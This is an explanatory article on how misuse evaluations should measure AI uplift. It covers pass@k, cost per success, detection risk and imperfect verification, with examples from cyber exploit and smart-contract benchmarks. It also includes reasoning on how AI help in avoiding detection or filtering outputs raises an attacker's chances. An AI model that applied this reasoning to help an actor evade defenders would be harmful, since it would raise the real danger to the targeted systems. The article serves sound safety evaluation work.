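# Measuring AI uplift in misuse evaluations when one success in many attempts is enough

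## Why misuse evaluations count one success in many attempts

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system could help a person do serious deliberate harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and outside research groups run these tests, often before a new model is released, and the results influence which safeguards the model gets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several large developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

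*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods. In automated assessments, software gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. In human uplift trials, evaluators compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

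Uplift is how much an AI system improves an actor's chance, speed or cost of success, compared with what the same actor could achieve without it. The actor is whoever is trying to do the harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several other uses of the word that contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, apply it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance between model versions, which may not change what a person can do.

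The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the system, using the other tools available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives internet access alone as an example. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) carried out a human uplift study on cyberattacks for RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, and want regulators to make developers report the uplift their models provide. The baseline also changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines and web pages now contain enough AI output to reach people in a group that is supposed to work without AI.

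An attempt is one complete try at the task, whose outcome the actor could find out and act on. In a run, the evaluator has the model work on a test task once, until it succeeds or reaches a preset limit. A run can be equivalent to an attempt. For example, an AI agent (a model that software connects to tools, so that it can act step by step) that tries to break into a test server does in one run roughly what it would do for an attacker in one attempt. Often, though, the two differ. One automated biology test, the VCT, has 322 scenario questions written by PhD-level virologists. A right answer counts as a successful run, but an actor's attempt would also have to include laboratory work, which the test does not involve.

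The success rate per attempt, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. Evaluators estimate it by counting how many attempts succeed. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that builds cyber challenges for AI models, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 22 of 100 runs, which puts p at about 22%.

### Why identical runs end differently

The same model, given the same instructions, can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next because its replies are partly random. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called "temperature" controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so one different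 word early on can change the rest of the reply.

The gap between attempts widens with agents, because a different word can change the command an agent runs and so the computer's response. Mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it.

Random sampling alone can make a model succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service requests to a shop and an airline, with a second model playing the customer. Each task kept the same opening prompt and database behaviour across trials, so only random sampling could make the results differ. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight trials was about 25%.

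A low p is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill. Irregular argues that models may have a capability and show it inconsistently, unlike a student who passes the same exam once in 50 attempts and was probably lucky. That seems right, though a model can also get an answer by luck. Whether it succeeded through skill or luck hardly matters to an actor who needs the result only once.

### At least once, or every time

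Suppose p is 2%. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, or 98%. If every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p, two attempts both fail with probability 0.98 × 0.98, about 96%, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one of them has succeeded. The probability of that is pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 1 the formula gives p, so pass@1 is the success rate per attempt. If p is 2%, the formula gives 18% at k = 10, slightly less than the 20% you would get by adding ten chances of 2%. The probability of at least one success first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 87% at the 100th. It never reaches 100%, and about thirteen of every hundred actors who made a hundred attempts each would still have no successes.

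Someone who sells a product has the opposite worry. A booking agent that gets four bookings in five right will annoy a great many customers, and what the seller needs to know is how often it works every time. That is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = p^k

A product that works 80% of the time works ten times running only 11% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | At least one success, p = 2% (pass@k) | All succeed, p = 80% (pass^k) |
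|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 3 | 6% | 51% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 30 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 87% | practically 0 |

The 80% system is better for any purpose, including harmful ones; it gives an actor a 96% chance of at least one success in two attempts. But the two measures track different properties. Pass@k measures capability, meaning whether the system can succeed at all within k tries, while pass^k measures reliability. A firm could sensibly discard a model with a p of 2% as useless for its business, but a misuse evaluator would have to ask how many tries an attacker gets.

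Both formulas apply to one task at a time, so it is a mistake to use the average p of a whole test in them. Suppose a test has two tasks, one with a p of 4% and one that the model can never do. The average p is 2%, for which the formula would give an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The true average is 49%, because the model will almost certainly succeed at the first task at least once and will never succeed at the second. The same effect explains GPT-4o's result on the retail tasks. If every task had a p of 61%, the model would have succeeded in all eight attempts only 2% of the time. It did so 25% of the time because it could do some of the tasks nearly always.

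### A measure from programming

Pass@k comes from code generation, where checking whether an attempt worked takes very little effort. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into working C++. In each trial, the system compiled one candidate program and ran it on test cases with known correct outputs. They measured "success rate at B", the share of programs for which the system found an acceptable version within B trials. The system's first choice was right about a quarter of the time, and the success rate rose to 44.7% within 100 trials. The formula above does not apply to these trials because it requires independent draws, whereas the system tried the likeliest candidates first and, in the better versions, used compiler errors to guide the search.

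Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit pass@k to that work and applied it to Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. They wrote 164 short Python problems, each with unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the right output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The success rate varied widely between problems. A single sample passed with probability 0.9 on a problem that asks for a function to add 1 to every number in a list, and with probability 0.005 on one about undoing a simple letter-shuffling code. At the lower rate, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred samples, although a handful of runs would have suggested that Codex could not solve the problem.

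Yao and colleagues associated pass@k with tasks "with good verification techniques", such as unit tests, where many tries let an agent discover a solution. They proposed pass^k for work that needs consistency, such as customer service. Anthropic similarly advises developers to use pass@k when one success is enough and pass^k when users expect a system to work every time.

Pass@k is the relevant measure for much misuse because one success can be enough. An attacker who wants to get into a network needs only one way in, and earlier failures may not affect the result. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for risk in general: attacks on AI systems with crafted prompts often fail on a single try, but repetition can bring the success rate close to 100%. The paper also states that the formula requires a verifiable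 yes-or-no outcome and independent attempts with a fixed p for each task. An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the last condition and may do better than the formula predicts, while one who repeats the same mistake may do worse.

### What the actor must be able to do

Pass@k fairly estimates a person's chance of success only if they can recognise the successful attempt and withstand the failed ones.

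Recognition comes first because an actor who can't tell which attempts succeeded gains much less from making many of them. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks it. In their tests, a refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests selected the sample, and 44.5% when the selected sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Taking a hundred samples therefore added about 40 percentage points with the unit tests and about 7 without them. An actor who can only pick a result at random has the same chance of success, p, however large k becomes.

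A programmer can run tests to see whether an attempt worked, and an intruder usually knows when they have got into a system. But someone who has tried to culture something in a flask may not know what the flask contains, and finding out takes money and time and risks exposure. The check can also be wrong. Kulal and colleagues allowed for this by letting the search use one set of test cases and judging the final program on a second, hidden set.

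Irregular describes a case in which failures are cheap. If each run costs $1 and one in a hundred works, an actor can expect to spend an average of $100 to get the first success, which a great many people can afford. If the actor can also choose among many targets, and a failed try leaves the target unchanged, the cost of the runs is the only obstacle. Irregular contrasts this with a skilled group, often backed by a state, that is targeting one particular live system. A single failure there can alert the defenders or permanently close that route. The k in the formula may then be three, or one, so a high success rate on the first try matters more than the price of a run.

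An evaluation that leaves out retries understates the danger from actors who can try repeatedly. But if it assumes a hundred attempts, it overstates the danger from actors who get only one. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, it would put their chance of success at 87% instead of 2%.

An evaluator therefore has to define an attempt, a success and a cost, and establish how checking differs between cyber attacks, biology and deception. The evaluator can then run the attempts, estimate pass@k, interpret few or no successes, and predict results beyond the runs made. After that, the evaluator has to compare the results with the baseline, since an actor without the AI system can retry too, and then check published results.

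## Deciding what counts as an attempt, a success and a cost

How much a success rate matters depends on who is trying, so an evaluator has to describe the actor before running the evaluation. Otherwise, the evaluator can choose a number of attempts after seeing the results that makes the same rate look harmless or alarming.

| Question to settle in advance | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Who performs the check? | Whether the actor could recognise a success, or only the evaluator |
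| What does one check cost? | The cost per success, most of which may go on checking |
| How often is the check wrong? | How many failures the actor pursues and how many successes they throw away |
| What does a failure do to the next attempt? | Whether the actor can keep trying |
| How many attempts can the actor afford? | The k in pass@k |

An evaluator may be able to check for success in a way that no actor could. Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text (the flag) on a computer. Software then compares the submitted string with the right one. A real network has no flag, but an attacker who gets in usually knows it, so the two checks roughly correspond. The checks don't correspond for the VCT, the virology test, because the evaluator marks the answers with a key that an actor would not have. An evaluator who asks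 the same question a hundred times and counts it as solved because one answer matched the key is in effect assuming that the actor could also tell which answer was right.

### Drawing a line around one attempt

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what AI security agents achieve for a given amount of money, tested offensive ability with Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. Each model tried each challenge three times, for a total of 117 runs, and could submit up to three answers for checking in each run. Counting such a run as one attempt is fair if a wrong guess has no consequences for the actor. If a wrong guess represents an action that would alert a defender, the evaluator should allow only one submission per run or count each submission as an attempt.

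An evaluation also needs a rule for counting refusals. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tool and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and scored 9.4%, so it succeeded in every run it did not refuse. The study counts refusals as failures, which is right for measuring what the product gives an actor as it stands, but it makes 9.4% a badly misleading estimate of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An evaluator can address both questions with the same runs by reporting the refusal rate next to the success rate.

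The evaluator also has to decide which costs to include. For Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* counted only the price of the model's tokens. It left out people's time and the computers that hosted the challenges, and priced the agent's command-line and Python tools at zero. Token costs are easy to record and may be most of the total cost of a fully automated attack, but they are a small part when a person has to read every output or buy materials to test it. One-off costs, such as building the software around the model, belong on a separate line because they don't grow with the number of attempts.

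### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, this comes to c/p. To see why, let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The actor always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and starts again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) had already used the same ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* to compare language models as economic tools.

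Irregular reports results for an unnamed leading model on two of its challenges. One involves an incorrectly used cryptographic scheme. The other involves moving between machines inside a network and exploiting a "1-day", a publicly known flaw that the target has not yet fixed.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
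| Cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network and 1-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular concludes that a challenge with a success rate this low should count as practically solved when the cost is manageable. It doesn't report the number of runs for either challenge, so both dollar figures are rough.

Failed runs account for nearly all of the spending. On the network challenge, there are about 23 failed runs for each success. A failed run costs about $42 because it continues to the limit, while a successful run stops at the goal and costs $7.15. An evaluator who reported only the cost of a successful run would understate the actor's expected bill by a factor of 135.

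The measure is also an average, so an actor who budgets exactly that amount will often have no successes. At a 1.7% success rate and $3.81 a run, $224 buys about 59 runs and a 63% chance of at least one success. A 90% chance takes 135 runs, or about $510. For the network challenge, a 90% chance costs about $2,200. These figures assume that runs are independent and p is fixed. An evaluator who knows roughly what the actor can spend should convert that budget into a number of attempts, k, and report pass@k as well as the average.

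Cost can change which model looks more dangerous. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of challenges at $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved only 86.4%, but *Beyond Success Rate* found it the cheapest per success. Irregular makes a similar point about a model no more capable than its predecessor but a hundred times cheaper to run. An attack that used to cost $100,000 would now cost $1,000, so many more people could afford it. A table of success rates would not show this change. At a 5% success rate, each success costs an average of $2 if a run costs ten cents and $2,000 if a run costs $100.

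The ratio is undefined when there are no successes. Irregular treats that result as a likely limit on the model's capability, but wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and human help. Failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

Irregular admits several weaknesses. A sophisticated group that has invested in its own tools may pay less per run than the evaluator did, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up pays more. Prices also fall. A challenge that costs $500 to solve now might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts beside the dollar figures or repeating the tests regularly. Test environments usually lack the active defences of live systems, which affect the success rate and the cost of a success. Money is also not the main obstacle for some actors.

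### When to stop a run

Part of the gap between Irregular's two challenges comes from the step limits the evaluator chose. The limit was 100 steps for the cryptographic challenge and 1,000 for the network challenge. Successful network runs cost $7.15 on average, so most of them probably ended long before the limit. If no successful network run cost more than $15, stopping every run at $15 would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to at most $361, with no change in the model.

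A limit can also be too low. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger allowances than usual: 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the allowance rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The long runs were still fairly cheap, at about $10 on average for AISI and never more than $60.

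AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several token limits. The cost is high when the limit is very low, because few or no runs succeed. It falls as a higher limit lets more runs reach the goal, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is the best estimate of what a sensible actor would pay, because such an actor would also give up on hopeless runs.

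The token limit with the highest success rate may not use the fewest tokens per success. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole allowance, the actor spends an average of at most 40 million tokens per success at the lower limit and at least 117 million at the higher one. An actor who can retry freely is better off with many short runs, while one who gets only a few tries is better off with long ones. The evaluator needs both the success rate and the tokens per success, and which one to use depends on how many attempts the actor has.

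One set of runs is enough to measure success at several spending limits. *Beyond Success Rate* recorded what each run spent and counted a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the run stayed within it. Counted this way, DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate was 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with the full $2.10. The method works because the agents did not know their budgets, so they could not have adapted to a smaller one.

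### When a failure ends the campaign

Irregular recommends its measure for actors with limited resources who attack many targets, not for skilled groups pursuing one well-guarded system. The first type can retry, and they face few consequences because attacks are hard to trace and defenders have to pick real attacks out of a great deal of harmless traffic and failed attempts. Many actors fall between the two types, and a small addition to the model covers them.

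Suppose that each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability h, because someone notices, the route closes or the actor loses their nerve. An attempt then has three possible results: success, with probability p; a failure that ends the campaign, with probability h(1 − p); or a harmless failure, after which the actor is back where they started. Harmless failures only cause delay. The chance that an actor with unlimited time and money eventually succeeds is therefore the share of successes among the attempts that settle the matter:

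eventual success = p / (p + h(1 − p))

| h, with p = 2% | Eventual success | Average attempts before the campaign is over | Campaigns lost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 67% | 34 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 17% | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 4% | 2 | 24.5 |
| 100% | 2% | 1 | 49 |

Even a small h greatly reduces the actor's chance of eventual success. If one failure in ten ends the campaign, that chance drops from certainty to 17%, however many attempts the actor could otherwise have made. If half of failures end it, the chance is 4%, only twice that of a single attempt. Pass@k for a hundred attempts would still be 87% in every row.

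None of this changes the expected cost per success. At $1 an attempt it is $50 in every row, because shorter campaigns cost less and the saving exactly offsets their lower chance of success. For an actor with an endless supply of targets, $50 is the right figure, and the lost campaigns in the last column are only a nuisance. An actor who wants one particular target has a single campaign, so the second column is the relevant one. An actor who can pay to find new targets falls between these two cases. If each replacement costs $200, an h of 10% adds $980 to the $50.

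The formula also shows that a test of p alone would miss one kind of uplift. With p at 2% and h at 10%, doubling p raises the chance of eventual success from 17% to 29%, and so does halving h. An AI system that halved h by helping an actor fail without being noticed would therefore be as useful to them as one that made each attempt twice as likely to work.

Runs on an undefended test server can't be used to estimate h. An evaluator can ask specialists for an estimate or build a test that includes defenders. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the result for several values of h. Treating h as constant is a simplification. Defenders may grow more watchful with each failed attempt, which would make later attempts go worse than the formula implies, and an actor who learns from failures may improve.

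### When checking costs more than trying

Irregular's calculation also assumes that the actor can tell at no cost whether a run worked. Suppose instead that this takes a final test, which is always accurate and costs C. An actor who tests every output then pays an average of (run cost + C)/p per success, where p is the chance that a run succeeds. If p is 1% and C is $5,000, the tests alone cost an average of $500,000 per success.

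An actor facing that bill would look for a cheaper filter to apply first. It might be a simulation, a knowledgeable friend or another AI model. Let s be its hit rate, the share of working outputs that it passes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failed outputs that it passes. A random output works and passes with probability ps, and fails but passes anyway with probability (1 − p)f. The actor pays for a run and a filter check on every output, pays for a final test on every output that passes, and keeps a success only from the working ones that get through:

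cost per success = (run + filter + [ps + (1 − p)f]C) / (ps)

In this example, 1% of outputs work (p = 0.01), and the filter passes 90% of working outputs (s = 0.9) and 5% of failing ones (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 work and the filter passes 90 of them. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 that fail. The actor therefore carries out 585 final tests to get 90 successes, or 6.5 tests per success, compared with 100 without a filter.

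How much that matters depends on C. If a run and a filter check together cost $1, they come to $111 per success. The 6.5 final tests add only $6.50 at $1 each, but $32,500 at $5,000 each. At the higher price, the actor would save just 0.3% if the model were free. Irregular's warning about falling prices is right when final tests are cheap, but when they are expensive, a cheaper model changes very little, and the evaluator should ask whether the model makes the tests better or cheaper.

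Some actors cannot run more tests even with more money, because each test uses up scarce material, takes months or risks exposure. Their success is then limited by the number of final tests rather than the number of outputs.

| Final tests available | Chance of success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 30 | 26% | 99% |

With three tests, an actor who picks outputs at random succeeds 3% of the time, and one who uses the filter succeeds 39% of the time. It takes about 51 outputs, on average, to produce three that pass the filter. Further outputs don't raise the success rate, because the actor has no tests left. Pass@k for a thousand outputs would nevertheless be above 99.9%.

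Before filtering, the odds that an output works are 1 to 99. Passing the filter multiplies those odds by s/f, here 18, which gives 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. Halving f to 0.025 would raise the three-test actor's chance from 39% to 61%, and so would doubling p. An AI system that was good at spotting bad outputs could therefore give this actor a large uplift without ever producing a better one, and an evaluation that measured only p would record no uplift.

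The actor might also apply two filters in a row. If the filters' mistakes are independent, 77% of the outputs that pass both will work, and three final tests are nearly always enough. If the second filter makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 15%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often each filter is wrong and whether the filters are wrong on the same outputs.

### Repeated sampling with imperfect tests

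An actor with no final test has to trust the filter and stop at the first output that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this situation in programming. Other researchers had suggested that a weak model could match a strong one by producing solutions until one passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues asked what happens when the check lets some wrong solutions through.

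They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex) and a similar set called MBPP. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests to represent the actor's own check and the extended tests to determine whether a solution was actually correct. They collected at least 200 solutions per model for each HumanEval+ task and 50 for each MBPP+ task, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. In one typical false positive, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program also cut off everything after the decimal point, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

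Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the error rate fell almost linearly as a model's single-sample accuracy rose. This limits repeated sampling, because however many solutions a model produces, the one it ends up with is only as likely to be right as a typical solution that passed the tests. If that likelihood is lower than a stronger model's accuracy on a single try, the weaker model can't match the stronger one by sampling more. Many of the models could not have matched a single GPT-4o sample even with unlimited attempts.

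Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false positives. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding nothing scored 0. They shuffled each model's 200 solutions per task 1,000 times and worked out the average score for every possible number of attempts. The best number was five or fewer for all four models compared (two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Code Llama) when the penalty was 4, and zero when the penalty was high enough.

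Later attempts are worse, even though each one is a fresh draw, because tasks differ in difficulty and those that need another attempt are more likely to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this with values from Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The check passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the chance of accepting a correct solution is 56% and the chance of accepting a wrong one is 11%. If the check rejects the first attempt, the task is probably hard, so the chances on the second are 26% and 19%. If the check rejects that too, the chances on the third are 15% and 21%. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

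The results cover only short programs and models that are now old. The original tests rejected no correct solutions, which is unusual for a check. Nobody knows what penalty would be realistic. For some models, including Code Llama, the share of false positives grew slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

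Repeated sampling can still make a weak model dangerous. The ceiling applies only to an actor who has to stop at the first output that passes. An actor who discovers a false positive and can carry on wastes one test and tries again, as in the cost formula above. A misuse actor also needs only one success, so they don't have to match a stronger model. The study is a better guide to actors who get one chance to use what they have made. With the earlier values (p = 1%, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05), such an actor's chance of success could never exceed about 15%.

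Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap if they had used the original tests both to select solutions and to score them. An evaluator who lets an agent retry until a check passes should therefore score the result with a stricter check that the agent never sees.

### Later work on imperfect checks

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a more general theory. They proved exactly how accuracy on a given problem depends on the check's ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the check becomes more lenient. They also compared keeping the first output that passes with drawing a fixed number of outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The first method is more accurate for the same amount of computing, but both approach the same accuracy as computing grows without limit, so a better selection method cannot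 make up for a poor check indefinitely.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula that covers any number of outputs. In the notation used here, the chance that the actor ends up with a working output is the chance that at least one output passes the check, multiplied by ps/(ps + (1 − p)f), the share of passing outputs that work. With the same values as before, ten outputs give a 7% chance and a hundred give 15%, which is already the ceiling. Pass@k would be 10% and 63%. The check's errors hardly matter with few outputs, but they come to determine the result as the number grows.

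Iyengar also found that f, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, rises with the strength of the model. On HumanEval+ the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong, and found that it falls as models get stronger. Both results can hold because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it does make are harder for the tests to catch.

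An evaluator therefore can't carry f over from an older model. On a very hard task, a new model might still have a p of 1% while its failures were much more convincing. If f rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the actor would need 34 final tests per success instead of 6.5, and would be worse off with the newer model unless their filter improved too.

Taking more judgements sometimes improves a filter. Iyengar used data in which eight AI models judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93% to 96%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgements added almost five percentage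 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with repeated judgements, finer scoring scales and separate criteria each making an AI judge more accurate, including on long tasks with tools. An evaluator should assume that an actor can improve s and f with effort, and test the best filter that the actor could plausibly assemble.

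A stricter filter isn't always better for the actor. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair, Iyengar found that an agent with one try fixed 32.5% of the faults when it submitted its work directly, but 25.1% when an AI judge could veto the submission. The judge rejected some correct repairs, and the agent had no second try to replace them. The best policy was no filter for one try, a lenient filter for two tries and a stricter one for four or more. An actor should filter strictly if it has many outputs and can run few final tests, but hardly at all if it has few outputs and tests are easy to run.

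## How the cost of checking differs between cyber attacks, biology and deception

An attacker can often copy the software they want to break into, attack the copy as many times as they like and see each result within seconds. Someone trying to make a biological agent has to wait for a laboratory result. Someone trying to deceive people learns the outcome from the people themselves, and each failure may use up a target. The number of attempts an evaluator can fairly assume therefore differs greatly between the three domains, and pass@k is often the wrong measure for deception.

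### Cyber attacks on a copy of the target

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to give an attacker some capability, such as running their own code on another person's machine. Another program can usually check whether an exploit works. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and related browsers, along with the patch for each flaw. A program then checked for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

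A program grades the exploits without a human or AI judge. For the higher capabilities, it sets a random challenge, replays the exploit three times with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three replays succeed. This rule caught a common kind of false success, in which an exploit relies on a fixed memory address and so works only while the layout stays the same. In the main experiment, 429 of the submitted exploits did this, and none earned credit.

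A check usually takes a few seconds at most, and the agent can request any number of them in a run of up to 300 turns (a turn is one model reply and one tool call), so one run can contain many attempts. Each model got three runs per flaw, and Lee and Brumley report the best of the three. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. Its 123 runs cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. That is roughly $1,400 for each flaw exploited, including the failed runs, which is well below the $10,000 bounty Google pays for the first working exploit of one of these flaws.

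The three-replay rule is a weak test of reliability because the agent can resubmit. An exploit that works half the time passes all three replays on 12.5% of submissions, so an agent that submitted it ten times would have a 74% chance of earning the credit. Lee and Brumley's statement that the rule undercounts unreliable exploits is true of a single submission, but an agent that resubmits keeps any credit it has earned. To measure how reliable the final exploit is, an evaluator could replay it thirty more times after the run and report how often it works.

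Which capability counts as success matters even more. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37, but Opus 4.7 never got as far as running its own code. An evaluation that stopped at the crash, as many earlier ones did, would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

Published totals can also differ because they allow different numbers of runs. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) credits Mythos Preview with 21 of the 41 flaws instead of 18. The higher total is a best-of-six result rather than a best-of-three result, because it includes a second set of three runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up.

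Cheng and colleagues also used SCONE-bench, in which a model must find a flaw in a smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain) and take the money in a local simulation. The simulated takings show whether an attempt worked. In the original version, Anthropic gave ten models eight trials at each of 405 contracts and counted the best trial. The models produced exploits for 207. An updated version has 12 newer cases, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them within eight trials. Counting the best of eight is fair here because blockchains are public. An actor could run almost the same simulation, discard seven failures without anyone noticing and use the trial that worked.

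Anthropic also tested agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation, for $3,476 in model fees. That is $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found, so an attacker would barely have broken even at October 2025 prices.

### How the success rule changes the count

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one two-hour run at each of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). A run counted as a success only if the agent retrieved a secret that only unauthorised code could reach and an AI judge found that it had used the flaw it was given. The usual defences were off in these runs, and the researchers then reran the successful tasks with them on.

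| Model | Flag captured by any flaw | Success by the intended flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

For a misuse evaluation, counting successes through any flaw is usually better, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in. GPT-5.5 is almost level with Mythos Preview on that count. Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter count because it compares agents on the same problem and helps a defender judge how serious a particular flaw is.

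The judge's mistakes also affect the stricter count. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human labels on 58 runs. One judge agreed every time. The other wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used an unrelated flaw, and it was the only judge used for the Mythos Preview results. If it made this mistake at the same rate there, the true figure would be about 152 instead of 157. The evaluator can make this small correction only because the judge was checked against human labels.

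Some of the 898 tasks are impossible. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of all the tasks, or about 27% of the possible ones if we take the middle of that range.

Epoch AI also lists how each cyber benchmark turns runs into a score. AISI reports the average success rate of single runs on its capture-the-flag challenges. SCONE-bench allows eight runs, and OpenAI allows 12 on its capture-the-flag challenges and 16 on its simulated networks. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task in a single run would score 10%, 57%, 72% and 81% under these four rules, so differences in scores between benchmarks may reflect little more than the number of runs allowed.

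### From the copy to a live target

All three benchmarks let an agent fail without penalty, and ExploitGym even lets it reset the target to a clean state. A live target may not allow that. Cheng and colleagues point out that a deployed exploit may get only one attempt, so people who buy and sell exploits value stability. They describe a case in which Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose published exploits worked only some of the time.

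An actor with a copy of the target can rehearse. Let p be the chance that one rehearsal produces a working exploit, k the number of rehearsals, and r the chance that an exploit that works on the copy also works on the real target. With one live attempt, the actor's chance of success is

success = [1 − (1 − p)^k] × r

If p is 2% and the actor rehearses a hundred times, the part in brackets is 87%. The actor then succeeds 78% of the time if r is 90%, and 17% of the time if r is 20%. An actor who can't rehearse and has to use the first output succeeds at most 2% of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore matter a great deal even when the target allows only one try, provided the actor can copy the target closely.

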